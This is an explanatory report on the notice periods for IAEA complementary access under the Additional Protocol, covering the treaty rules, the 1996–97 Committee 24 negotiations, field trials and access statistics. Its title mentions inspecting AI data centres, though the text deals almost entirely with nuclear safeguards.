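# Notice periods for IAEA complementary access under the Additional Protocol, and what they imply for inspecting AI data centres

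## What complementary access is and what notice the treaty requires

Complementary access means visits that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) make under the Additional Protocol, a treaty that a state adds to its basic nuclear inspection agreement with the IAEA. The Protocol lets inspectors visit many places that the basic agreement does not. The IAEA must normally give the state at least 24 hours' written notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for an ordinary check and want to see another building there, two hours' notice is enough.

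Both periods are a compromise. Nuclear plant operators need some warning so that they can follow safety rules, arrange escorts and protect legitimate secrets. But a state that is hiding something can use the same hours to remove equipment, destroy records and scrub the floor, so the longer the notice, the less it proves when inspectors find nothing. Inspections of AI data centres (buildings or campuses housing many specialised chips that train or run AI models) involve the same trade-off, but with a different kind of evidence.

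### The safeguards agreement and the Protocol

Each state that has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Finland brought the first one into force in 1972, according to the IAEA's *Legally Bound*. These agreements follow a model, INFCIRC/153, which is included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. The state declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, keeps accounts of it and reports to the IAEA. Inspectors check the reports against the state's records, and the records against the material.

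Under that agreement, inspectors on a routine inspection may only look at records and visit "strategic points", which are locations inside a facility that the IAEA and the state have settled beforehand. To see anything more, the IAEA needs a special inspection, for which it must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. This system works reasonably well for noticing that declared plutonium has gone missing, but poorly for finding a plant that the state never declared.

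The IAEA's Board of Governors, its 35-state policy body, approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997, and the IAEA published the text as INFCIRC/540. In an overview of the strengthened safeguards system, the IAEA described the Protocol's main aim as providing assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. The state must declare much more than before, including a map of each nuclear site with a description of every building on it, research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material, uranium mines, and workshops that make equipment such as rotor tubes for centrifuges. The first declaration is due within 180 days and an update is due every 15 May. Complementary access is the IAEA's right to visit these places and, within limits, places that appear in no declaration.

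Complementary access still has that role. When the IAEA plans its work in a country, it maps how the state could obtain material for a weapon, including steps that would take place at undeclared plants. For these steps, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) names complementary access as the main tool in the field, alongside analysis at headquarters.

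The same report counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol in force, including 138 with comprehensive agreements. In the other 47, the IAEA has no right of complementary access unless the state has agreed to apply a Protocol provisionally. The number of states with a Protocol in force was still 144 at the end of 2025, when another 12 states, including Iran, had signed one but not brought it into force. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted in June 2026. That brings the total to 146 if no other state has joined or left.

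The six Protocol states without comprehensive agreements include the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Arms Control Association explains that these five have voluntary agreements covering selected civilian facilities. The Board let them choose which of the model's measures to accept. Protocol states with comprehensive agreements must accept all of the measures, including the notice periods.

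### Article 4, from the first question to the visit

Article 4 of the Model Additional Protocol sets out the rules on notice, along with several others that affect how much warning a state actually gets. This section covers them in the order a state would encounter them.

If the IAEA wants access because of a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it, it must give the state a chance to clear the matter up before requesting a visit. The IAEA may skip this step if it considers that delay would prejudice the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw any conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

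Article 4 sets no time limit for the state's explanation, so the state can have much more than 24 hours' warning. Suppose the IAEA writes on 1 March to ask about a workshop, the state replies on 20 March, and the IAEA finds the reply unconvincing and sends its notice the same afternoon. The notice period is one day, but the state has known for nearly three weeks which building interests the inspectors. When the IAEA visits a declared site only to check that nothing undeclared is there, it does not need to ask such a question first, so the notice can be the state's first warning.

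The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit and the activities the inspectors plan to carry out. This is fair to the operator, who has to prepare. But a state with something to hide can also learn from the notice roughly what the inspectors suspect and how they hope to detect it.

The general rule is at least 24 hours. The shorter period of at least two hours applies under three conditions. The place must be on a site, which is the area that the state has declared around a nuclear facility or certain other locations. The IAEA must want access in conjunction with another visit to that same site. And the IAEA must ask for the shorter period, since it does not apply automatically. The other visit has to be one of these:

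- a design information verification, in which inspectors check that a facility is built and used as the state has declared;
- an ad hoc inspection, which serves to check the state's first report on its nuclear material, changes since that report, or material entering or leaving the country;
- a routine inspection, the regular check of records and material.

A special inspection is not on the list.

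The notice period drops from 24 hours to two when the IAEA is carrying out another inspection at the same site that day. Declaring a place is not enough to shorten the notice. A declared uranium mine gets 24 hours, and so does a building in the middle of a declared site if the IAEA is not carrying out another inspection there that day. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* comes close to presenting the difference as one between declared and undeclared places, with 24 hours for locations that the state has not declared and two hours for certain inspections of declared facilities. That summary is accurate, but it leaves out the declared places that get 24 hours.

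The other inspection normally requires notice too. Before a routine inspection of a power reactor, for instance, the IAEA must give at least a week's notice, naming the inspectors and the facility and, if the inspectors are coming from abroad, the place and time of their arrival in the country. The operator therefore knows a week ahead that inspectors are coming, but may learn only two hours beforehand that they also want to see the storage shed behind the turbine hall. The two-hour rule conceals only the choice of building, which is of little use if the site has just one building worth hiding. The rule is much stronger when the IAEA requests access during an unannounced routine inspection, which INFCIRC/153 allows in some cases, because the two hours' notice may then be the operator's first warning.

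In "exceptional circumstances" the notice may be shorter than two hours. The protocol does not define the phrase and sets no minimum notice. To learn what the negotiators meant by it, one has to consult the record of the talks, which Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) assembled in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*.

The two-hour right also applies only within the "site", whose boundary the state draws in the information it gives the IAEA about the facility. The state has to include co-located installations that provide essential services, such as waste treatment and storage. If the IAEA thinks a workshop outside the boundary belongs with the facility, it can ask the state what happens there and who runs it, and the state must make "every reasonable effort" to answer. A visit to the workshop would need 24 hours' notice.

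Access takes place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. Notice given on a Friday afternoon may therefore last the whole weekend where Saturday is not a working day, and two hours' notice given late in the day may run into the next morning. The IAEA could avoid these delays by timing its notice carefully.

Twenty-four hours' notice would also be of little use if inspectors had to apply for visas first. Where a state requires visas, the Protocol obliges it to issue them within a month of a request, for multiple entries and for at least a year. Inspectors are also designated in advance. A state has three months to reject an official whom the IAEA proposes, and if it does not respond, the official counts as accepted.

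The state may send its own people along with the inspectors, provided that this does not delay or otherwise impede the inspectors, so it cannot make them wait for a late escort. Within 60 days of the visit, the IAEA must tell the state what it did. If the visit concerned a question or an inconsistency, the IAEA must also report the results within 30 days of establishing them.

### Where inspectors may go, and what they may do there

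The IAEA may not seek to verify the state's declaration "mechanistically or systematically". It cannot simply work through the list of buildings, and each visit needs a purpose that the Protocol allows for that class of location. Article 5 sets out the classes and Article 6 the permitted activities.

Inspectors may visit any place on a site, on a selective basis, to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities. They do not need grounds for suspicion. They may look around, take environmental samples (swipes, soil, water or vegetation, which a laboratory can test for traces of nuclear material), use radiation detectors and apply seals. They may also use other objective methods that are technically proven and that the Board has agreed to.

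The same purpose applies to several kinds of declared location away from the sites: uranium mines, plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore, large stocks of material not yet pure enough for fuel, nuclear material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, and certain wastes containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors may have a quantity of material to check at these locations, so they are also allowed to count items, measure and sample the material, and read records of its origin and destination.

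If a state says it has decommissioned a facility by removing its essential equipment, it must let inspectors confirm this. The inspectors may use the same methods as on a site.

The state also declares some places that need not contain nuclear material, such as research laboratories, makers of centrifuge parts, and users of certain imported equipment. If they are outside a site, the IAEA may visit them only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. Inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records. The state's duty is also weaker here, because if it is "unable" to provide access, it need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay.

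The last category is any other location that the IAEA specifies. It covers undeclared locations and gives the IAEA the narrowest right of access. The IAEA must have a question or an inconsistency to resolve, and it must give 24 hours' notice, since an undeclared location is not on any site and the two-hour rule cannot apply. At first, inspectors may only take environmental samples at the location and in its immediate vicinity. They will presumably see the room while sampling, but visual observation is not the purpose of the visit at this stage. If the results leave the matter unresolved, they may then use visual observation and radiation detectors, along with any further measures that the state agrees to. If the state is unable to let the inspectors in, it may offer adjacent locations or other means instead.

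If catching cheats were the only aim, one would choose nearly the reverse of these rules. A state that wanted to enrich uranium in secret would be unlikely to do it in a building it had declared to the IAEA. It would use a warehouse somewhere else, where the Protocol allows longer notice, the smallest set of activities and an alternative to entry. The state would probably have even more warning than the notice period, because the IAEA must normally put its question to the state first. But the clause lets the IAEA name any location in the country, including a military base or a factory, so governments understandably want limits on that power. Putting sampling first also makes sense if the state may have cleared the site, because dust may remain after the machines have gone.

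Article 9 also allows the IAEA to sample air, water and soil over a wide area to look for undeclared activity somewhere within it. The IAEA may not ask for this until the Board has approved the method and the procedures.

### Managed access

If a state requests it, Article 7 requires the IAEA and the state to arrange managed access, meaning agreed limits on what the inspectors see. Three grounds are permitted: preventing the spread of information that would help others build weapons, ensuring safety or physical protection, and protecting proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The first matters when an international team walks through an enrichment plant.

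Whatever arrangements the parties agree, the IAEA must still be able to provide credible assurance that there are no undeclared materials or activities at the location, and to resolve the question that prompted the visit. The state might cover a piece of equipment, for example, but it could not rely on Article 7 to close off a whole hall if the inspectors' question was about the hall.

When a state submits its declaration, it may tell the IAEA where it expects to want managed access, so that the two sides can discuss the details before inspectors arrive. It may also raise the matter for the first time after receiving notice. Article 7 does not provide for extending the notice period during these discussions, nor does it limit how long they may take. An operator given two hours' notice could therefore cause delay by prolonging the discussions, without refusing anything.

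### The same periods beside those for ordinary inspections

The table compares the Protocol's periods with those in the model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, which continue to apply to ordinary inspections.

| Visit | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| *Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540)* | | |
| Complementary access, general rule | Any location that Article 5 covers | 24 hours |
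| Complementary access alongside a design information verification, ad hoc or routine inspection, if the IAEA asks for the shorter period | Any place on the same site | 2 hours; less in exceptional circumstances |
| *Safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153)* | | |
| Routine inspection of plants (other than reactors) handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and of sealed stores of such material | Strategic points and records | 24 hours |
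| All other routine inspections, including those of reactors | Strategic points and records | 1 week |
| A portion of routine inspections, chosen by random sampling | Strategic points and records | None |
| Ad hoc inspection of the state's first report, or of changes since | Before strategic points are settled, wherever the first report or related inspections indicate nuclear material | 1 week |
| Ad hoc inspection of material entering or leaving the country | The location that the state has notified | 24 hours |
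| Design information verification | The facility | 1 week |
| Special inspection | Additional locations, in agreement with the state | As promptly as possible after consultation |

The older agreement already had a 24-hour notice period for the most sensitive plants. In one respect it goes further than the Additional Protocol, because it allows some inspections with no notice, as a supplement to announced ones. For these unannounced inspections, the IAEA must take account of the plant's operating programme, minimise practical difficulties for the operator and, whenever practicable, periodically tell the state the general periods in which it expects to carry out announced and unannounced inspections. During an unannounced inspection, inspectors may go only to strategic points in facilities that the state has declared.

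The Protocol mostly changed the range of places inspectors could visit. For a location outside the declared facilities, the safeguards agreement offered a special inspection, which required the state's agreement and a prior consultation of no fixed length. The Protocol replaced that consultation with a notice period set in hours, though it kept some consultation for questions and inconsistencies by giving the state a chance to explain.

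### If the state refuses

These periods are all minimums that bind the IAEA, which may give more notice than the treaty requires but not less. Under Article 5 the state "shall provide" access, so the notice period is not time for it to decide how to respond. A state that spends the 24 hours deliberating and then asks for another week has not met its obligation.

A state must provide access to places on a site, to the mines, stocks and wastes, and to decommissioned facilities, with no alternative. For the other declared locations and for undeclared ones, a state that is "unable" to provide access may offer something else. "Unable" would not naturally cover a state that is merely unwilling. But the Protocol does not define inability or name anyone to judge a claim of it, and a government can usually find a reason that sounds like inability, such as a safety problem, a private owner who objects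 or a military officer who cannot be reached.

The Protocol has no provision for a state that simply refuses access. It sets no penalty, no deadline by which an obstructed visit must go ahead, and no rule that allows the IAEA to presume that the state is hiding something. The provisions of the safeguards agreement do apply to the Protocol where they are relevant and compatible. Under INFCIRC/153, a disagreement over the need for extra access in a special inspection goes to the agreement's procedure for settling disputes, and a separate paragraph covers cases where action by the state is "essential and urgent". A refused visit under the Protocol could presumably be handled the same way, but this is an inference.

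Beyond that, the Board can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Under the IAEA's Statute, it must then report the finding to all member states and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). None of this happens within hours. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over failures to cooperate that went back to 2019 and concerned nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations, according to a resolution text from the IAEA (2026). That finding rested on Iran's safeguards agreement, since Iran has never brought its Additional Protocol into force. The Board then delayed the report to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course, and according to the UK government, it did so again in September 2025.

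## How the 24-hour and two-hour periods were chosen, 1991–1997

Governments negotiated the Additional Protocol because of what inspectors found in Iraq in 1991. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA had been inspecting its declared facilities. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the inspectors far wider rights, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design weapons. Pre-war estimates had put Iraq at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb, according to *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004). David Kay, an IAEA inspections official, later told US senators that it had been 12 to 18 months away.

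Iraq carried out part of the programme at its Tuwaitha research centre, next door to two declared research reactors and a fuel laboratory that inspectors knew well. Rosenthal and colleagues report that elsewhere on the site, Iraq separated plutonium, converted uranium into forms suitable for enrichment, and tested machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. Inspectors on a routine visit could go only to the agreed strategic points, so they had no ordinary way to find out what was in the next building.

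The IAEA could in theory have asked for a special inspection. But until 1993 it had carried out only one, in Romania, where a new government had invited it to investigate its predecessor's activities. At least one member state suspected Tarmiya, an Iraqi enrichment site away from Tuwaitha, before the Gulf War. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up a tip about the site, since it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

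North Korea showed how slow the special inspection procedure could be. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two places that looked like disguised stores of nuclear waste in American satellite images. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. The IAEA then formally requested a special inspection, North Korea refused again, and the Board gave it three months to comply. It refused a third time and threatened to leave the NPT.

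### Surprise as an early aim

Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, wanted more scope for unannounced inspections from the start. In 1993 an advisory group of safeguards experts recommended a range of stronger measures. Some governments disliked these proposals. Germany worried that the IAEA would come to look like an "international police force", and India spoke of "police on the prowl".

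The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, then set up a two-year study called Programme 93+2 to develop and test the recommendations. A paper titled *Programme 93+2* lists no-notice inspections among the measures in the programme's field trials, and defines them as inspections where the state has no advance notice of the timing, location or activities. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1994) included a wider right to "prompt access on short notice or no notice" among the proposals that might follow. It also suggested opening more regional offices, partly because inspectors who live nearby can arrive sooner.

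INFCIRC/153 already allowed the IAEA to carry out a portion of routine inspections without notice, so these needed no new treaty. The IAEA began to introduce unannounced inspections in early 1996, after consulting the national authorities, and the Acronym Institute reported that the IAEA was carrying out no-notice inspections at centrifuge plants. But the IAEA needed new authority to enter the other buildings on a site.

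In June 1996 the Secretariat put a draft protocol before the Board. Under the draft, inspectors already on a site for another visit could see any other place there without notice. Italy, speaking for the European Union, asked instead for 24 hours' notice of all complementary access, as Rosenthal and colleagues record. The Board passed the draft to a new committee.

### The argument in Committee 24

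The committee was open to every IAEA member state. It was the 24th that the Board had created, so it became known as Committee 24, and it met from July 1996 to April 1997. The main proposals on notice were these:

| When | Who | On a site, during another visit there | Anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Secretariat, first three drafts | None | 24 hours |
| After the July 1996 meetings | Japan, Belgium, Egypt, Germany | 24 hours | 24 hours |
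| October 1996 | Algeria | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| October 1996 | Egypt, Syria | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| October 1996 | Australia | 24 hours, but access within two hours if the IAEA thinks that longer notice would prejudice the visit | 24 hours |
| January 1997 | Germany | Two hours "or even less", if the IAEA asks | 24 hours |
| January 1997 | Chairman's fifth draft | At least two hours, if the IAEA asks; none in exceptional circumstances | 24 hours |
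| January 1997 | Syria, Saudi Arabia | 48 or even 72 hours | 48 or even 72 hours |
| February 1997 | Chairman's sixth draft, in substance the final text | At least two hours, if the IAEA asks; less in exceptional circumstances | 24 hours |

Most of the dispute was about visits to a site where inspectors were already working. The arguments for longer notice were mostly practical. Many buildings on a nuclear site contain no nuclear material and may stay locked for days, and the officials who accompany the inspectors may have no right to enter them. Belgium thought 24 hours' notice was essential in every case to avoid confusion. Japan thought a day's notice would reduce the state's practical difficulties and the visits would still be effective.

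Some governments thought that even 24 hours' notice might be too short for places away from nuclear sites. Argentina pointed out that gaining entry to private property could take longer. Chile was concerned about places over which the state has no direct authority, and Brazil also doubted that a day was enough.

In July 1996 the Secretariat replied with an example in which an inspector, visiting a facility with a local escort, asks what is behind a door in the control room. It said that requiring 24 hours' notice for that question would be unreasonable. But if the inspector wanted to enter an adjacent building that was not in daily use and could not be opened at once, the state might reasonably ask for some notice. This concession already pointed towards a notice period of hours rather than none.

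In October the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland, New Zealand and Nigeria opposed the 24-hour rule. The Netherlands opposed it for visits to a site under inspection, where it wanted some notice, but short enough that inspectors would not have to leave and come back. Three EU members now opposed 24 hours on such sites, which greatly weakened the position that Italy had presented in June.

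National interests explain part of this division. The nuclear-weapon states tended to favour the strictest measures because, as Rosenthal and colleagues note, they did not have to worry about applying them at home. According to Hirsch, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, all with large civilian nuclear industries, opposed American efforts to strengthen the draft. They objected that the draft would not apply to the United States, and President Clinton eased the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures there as fully as the NPT allowed. But Finland, New Zealand and Nigeria, which had no nuclear weapons and would have to accept the full Protocol, still wanted short notice.

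The requests for 36 or 48 hours' notice would have weakened inspection rights the IAEA already had. As worded, they conflicted with the unannounced inspections that these states' safeguards agreements allowed. Routine inspections at the most sensitive plants needed only 24 hours' notice, so a storage shed beside a plutonium plant would have had up to twice as much warning as the plant itself.

### How two hours became the minimum

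In October the Secretariat dropped the phrase "no notice". It explained that it had meant short notice, since some notice was clearly necessary, and that its field trials had used a maximum of two hours. The chairman's next draft listed the competing versions, including short notice "not exceeding two hours".

Germany, which had earlier asked for 24 hours everywhere, offered a compromise in January 1997. The general rule would be 24 hours, but for a place on a site where inspectors were already working, the IAEA could shorten the notice to two hours "or even less". Germany had been a reluctant supporter of stronger safeguards in general. According to Oliver Meier, whom Rosenthal and colleagues quote, it took a personal call from Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change its position. It is unclear whether that call affected the notice clause.

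Most speakers supported the German text, but many also wanted an Australian amendment setting a two-hour minimum for the notice period. Australia argued that anything shorter might cause problems for certain states. The Netherlands warned that even two hours might not be enough to find officials to accompany the inspectors.

In the trials, and in one version of the chairman's draft, two hours was the most warning a state would get. The amendment made it the normal minimum in the final text. A state that could open a door in ten minutes may therefore keep inspectors waiting for two hours without breaking any rule, and the IAEA can draw no conclusion from the wait.

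The United States supported the compromise, arguing that it was nothing new because in practice the IAEA had come to give two hours' notice even of inspections it called "unannounced". Neither the committee's records nor the Protocol deals with a request for complementary access during an unannounced routine inspection, but the natural reading is that the two-hour rule applies there as well.

The United Kingdom raised a different concern, about the requirement to state the reasons for a visit and the planned activities. It wanted to be sure that a state could not use this information to delay access after the notice period ended, for instance by disputing the reasons. The requirement stayed in the text.

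### What "exceptional circumstances" meant to the negotiators

An exception was first proposed as a condition for giving less than a day's notice. In October 1996 Japan proposed 24 hours as the normal period, with shorter notice only in very exceptional cases. Turkey wanted similar wording added to the German compromise, so that the IAEA could use the two-hour period only in exceptional cases.

The chairman's fifth draft allowed even shorter notice as an exception. The IAEA could ask for access at two hours' notice whenever inspectors were on the site, and in exceptional circumstances it would not have to give any advance notice. Much of the remaining debate was about how to limit this.

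Japan accepted the draft on the understanding that the phrase covered, for example, "hot pursuit" or "a clear and present danger" of the kind that had existed in Iraq. It also asked for softer wording, under which the notice "may be less than two hours". South Korea supported the change and wanted a very strict interpretation.

The Secretariat answered that it could not list every exceptional circumstance in advance. It accepted Japan's understanding and wording, but found "hot pursuit" too dramatic. It also wanted the phrase to cover an inspector on a site who sees something they do not understand and asks for an explanation and access.

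That example is much less exceptional than Japan's. Inspectors would rarely have to chase escaping evidence, but they might notice an unexplained pipe or a recently bricked-up doorway on an ordinary visit. The two sides agreed on the words but gave quite different examples of what they meant, so the record could be cited for either a state's narrow reading or the IAEA's broader one. The IAEA has the stronger position because it alone decides when circumstances are exceptional.

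Syria and Saudi Arabia made a last attempt to lengthen the general notice period to 48 or even 72 hours. They argued that countries had different procedures for admitting inspectors and their equipment, and that a longer period would spare inspectors trouble on arrival. The chairman declined to reopen the question because INFCIRC/153 already contained a 24-hour period. His sixth draft, in February 1997, adopted Japan's wording, and neither the committee nor the Board commented further on the clause.

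### What the field trials tested

The Secretariat's best evidence for short notice came from field trials. In January 1997 it told the committee that inspectors who had arrived at a location and sought very quick access to places on the site had got it within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. No delegation questioned the figure.

These trials depended on volunteers. By August 1994, 20 states had offered to help with trials of environmental sampling and other new measures, according to the IAEA. They included Argentina, Germany and Japan, all of which later pressed for more time in some form. None of the four states that later demanded more than 24 hours (Algeria, Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia) was among the 20. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) counted 20 states as directly involved, but some of these may have contributed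 only development work or expert advice rather than hosting trials. The summary of the Secretariat's January 1997 statement does not list the countries where the 35 cases took place or the kinds of building involved.

The IAEA's staffing of the trials may also have helped. The agency was short of people and could not let the trials disrupt its normal inspections, so it used support staff from headquarters whenever possible. But for some activities it needed experienced inspectors who already knew the facilities. If such inspectors made the 35 requests, they would have known whom to ask and roughly where everything was. Rosenthal and colleagues record China's complaint in December 1994 that significant questions about the results of the field trials were still open, though China may not have had the access trials in mind.

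In nearly all of the 35 cases, a cooperative host found the key and an escort quickly. This is good evidence against the claim that operators need a day to open a building on their own site, but weaker evidence of how quickly a government that had not volunteered would give access.

The trials did not test whether a cheating state could hide evidence in the time available. Such a test would have required a host to conceal something and inspectors to look for it after delays of different lengths. Quick access does not show that nothing was hidden, because a cheating state could carry out a box of documents and still open the door within 15 minutes.

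The negotiators had some reason to think that a few hours' notice would not ruin an inspection, because traces of nuclear material are hard to remove in two hours. Inspectors had begun to take swipe samples in Iraq. In North Korea, swipes from the sealed boxes used for handling plutonium helped to show that the country had separated plutonium several times, not once as it had declared. But many parts of Iraq's programme, such as the workshops that made centrifuge components, used no nuclear material and would have left no such traces. If the machines were removed before an inspector arrived, the inspector might find only an empty room.

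Most workshops of that sort would be outside any declared nuclear site, so the notice period would be 24 hours. The 35 cases are no guide to that period, because they all took place on sites where inspectors had already arrived. The Secretariat proposed 24 hours in its first draft, and the chairman defended the figure by pointing to the older agreement. The recorded arguments about it concern private owners, the limits of state authority and border formalities, and none includes an estimate of how long a state would need to empty a building.

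## An ordinary year: how often the IAEA uses complementary access, and where

Since the field trials of the 1990s, complementary access has become a regular but small part of the IAEA's work. In 2018 inspectors used it 183 times, out of 3,011 visits of all kinds. That year 129 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, so the average was between one and two per state, and many states probably had none.

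### A two-hour visit, step by step

Australia brought its Protocol into force on 12 December 1997, earlier than any other state listed in the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023*. Inspectors first carried out complementary access there a year and a half later, on 23 June 1999, and first visited a uranium mine soon afterwards, according to a timeline by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO). Australia's first declaration was due in June 1998, so if it arrived on time, the IAEA had about a year to study it before the first access.

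The mine would have had 24 hours' notice, because two hours' notice is allowed only at a nuclear site where inspectors are already at work. The visit described here is imaginary but follows the Protocol's rules.

Two inspectors arrive at a research centre at nine in the morning to compare a reactor with its declared design. The operator has had at least a week's notice, and an official from the national safeguards authority is there to accompany them. At ten the inspectors hand the official a written notice that they want to see a storeroom in a building 300 metres away, which the state has declared as a former chemistry laboratory. The notice states that they will look around, measure radiation and take swipe samples to check that the building holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

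The notice period ends at noon. Until then the inspectors carry on with the reactor, so they lose little time by waiting. Meanwhile, the official has to find someone with a key, ask the centre's radiation protection staff whether the room is safe, and settle any request for managed access, for example if the operator wants to cover a customer's equipment on one of the benches. The state doesn't have to use the full two hours, so if everything is ready by half past ten, it can let the inspectors in then.

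Once inside, the inspectors compare the room with its description in the declaration. They might ask about a capped pipe or a patch of new concrete. They measure radiation, take wipe samples from a few surfaces and record where each sample came from. In a small room this could take less than an hour.

The laboratory work takes much longer. The IAEA analyses environmental samples at its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, and at partner laboratories in member states. Inspectors collected 600 samples in 2023 across all types of visit, according to an IAEA summary of that year. In 2024 the IAEA told member states that the yearly number had doubled over the past decade and that demand had outgrown the laboratories' capacity. The wait for results kept growing between 2019 and 2022. It then shortened as some of the main laboratories increased their output, but the IAEA did not think they could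 sustain the increase.

The IAEA has 60 days to tell the state what its inspectors did, even if the laboratory has not yet analysed the swipes. It has 30 days to report results on a question or an inconsistency, but that period starts only once it has those results. A slow laboratory can therefore keep the IAEA and the state waiting for months without anyone missing a deadline.

All this depends on an official who can get inspectors in, and some states do not have one. An official who has to ask the operator for permission can do little in two hours. In its statement for 2023, the IAEA said it had found problems with some national authorities, including over access for inspectors. It added that some of these authorities lacked legal powers, resources or technical skills, or were not independent of the plant operators.

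Inspectors practise these visits at working nuclear facilities. The IAEA noted in its 2025 report to the General Conference that the courses rely heavily on member states for facilities and staff. The training therefore has the same limitation as the field trials, because the hosts have chosen to help. An inspector may first meet an unwilling host on a real visit.

### How often inspectors use the right

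The table lists the number of complementary accesses alongside the IAEA's other work in the field. The counts for 2014 and 2015 come from *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (IAEA, 2016), and those for 2017 and 2018 from *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019). The last row covers July 2021 to June 2022 and comes from *Hiroshima Report 2023(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (Hiroshima for Global Peace, 2023). The totals, shares and averages are calculated from these counts.

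| Period | Inspections | Design information verifications | Complementary accesses | All field visits | Complementary access as share of all | States with both agreements | Average per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,114 | 618 | 78 | 2,810 | 2.8% | 118 | 0.7 |
| 2015 | 2,118 | 623 | 64 | 2,805 | 2.3% | 121 | 0.5 |
| 2017 | 2,102 | 601 | 140 | 2,843 | 4.9% | 127 | 1.1 |
| 2018 | 2,195 | 633 | 183 | 3,011 | 6.1% | 129 | 1.4 |
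| July 2021 to June 2022 | 2,262 | 676 | 140 | 3,078 | 4.5% | 132 | 1.1 |

The averages count only states with comprehensive agreements. Adding the six other Protocol states (India and the five nuclear-weapon states) would make little difference, and the 2018 figure would still round to 1.4.

World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* (2019) gives the same totals for 2017 and 2018, but describes complementary access as entry "within 24 hours". The 24 hours are the minimum notice, not a deadline for entry.

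The number of complementary accesses more than doubled between 2015 and 2017, probably in part because Iran applied its Protocol provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, which opened a large nuclear programme to these visits. But Iran allowed no complementary access in the twelve months to June 2022, and the count for that period was still 140, the same as in 2017. Inspectors must therefore have carried out complementary access in other states more than twice as often as in 2015, although the number of states with both agreements had grown by only 9%. The count might have been higher still without the pandemic restrictions that remained in place during those months.

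The total number of field visits changed much less, rising by about a tenth between 2014 and 2021–22. An IAEA summary gives 3,136 for 2023 without separating out complementary access, and the IAEA reported more than 3,000 for 2024. The total has little room to grow. In its statement for 2023, the IAEA wrote that its funds had not kept pace with the number of agreements, facilities and tonnes of material it has to cover. To make many more complementary accesses, it would probably have to give up some other visits or add the new ones to trips it was already making.

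A low count does not necessarily mean that the IAEA is neglecting a state, because the Protocol sets no quota. In its 2018 report, the IAEA wrote that it carries out complementary access "as necessary" before it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state has remained in peaceful activities, including any the state might have failed to declare. The IAEA drew this conclusion for 70 of the 129 states in 2018. For the other 59, it concluded only that the declared material had remained in peaceful activities, and was still evaluating whether there were undeclared materials or activities.

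A state benefits from the broader conclusion because the IAEA, once it has drawn that conclusion and made the necessary arrangements, can check declared facilities less often and less intensively. Operators may find a request for access at two hours' notice annoying, but a good record of such visits can help spare them some routine inspections later.

### Which places inspectors visit

The IAEA's published overview of field activities gives one worldwide figure for complementary access, without dividing it by type of location or length of notice. The full annual report has an appendix on activities under Additional Protocols and another with data for each state, but the IAEA marks the report as restricted and proposes only the opening statement and its background for release. Other figures still narrow down what the breakdown could be.

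Complementary access at two hours' notice has to accompany an inspection or a design information verification on the same site. In 2018 the IAEA carried out 2,828 of these inspections and verifications. Even if all 183 complementary accesses that year had been at two hours' notice, inspectors would have requested one on only about one in 15 of those occasions. The equivalent figure for 2015 is one in 43. The rate in Protocol states could be somewhat higher, because the totals include inspections in states without a Protocol, where the IAEA cannot make the request. But most inspections clearly involve no such request.

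Buildings on nuclear sites probably account for most complementary accesses, though this is inferred from the time visits take and not from a count. In 2018 the IAEA's fieldwork took about four and a half calendar days per visit, including travel and rest. Inspectors who are already on a site can add another building in a few hours, while a separate trip to a mine may take most of a week. The IAEA also tries to meet several objectives during a single visit.

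The visits are probably also uneven between countries. At the end of 2023, 66 of the 136 states with both agreements also had a small quantities protocol. This suspends most of the ordinary safeguards procedures for states with little or no nuclear activity, and the current version excludes any state that has or plans a nuclear facility. The IAEA can make few visits at two hours' notice in states with the protocol, because it seldom has another inspection under way there. If the proportion was similar in 2018 and all that year's visits were to the other states, those states would have had nearly three each on average.

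A state with a small quantities protocol can still have sites worth visiting. Namibia, for example, has such a protocol and is among the world's largest uranium producers. Inspectors would give 24 hours' notice to visit a Namibian mine, as they would in Australia. Mines are hard to conceal or clear out in a day, so the longer notice matters less there than at a workshop.

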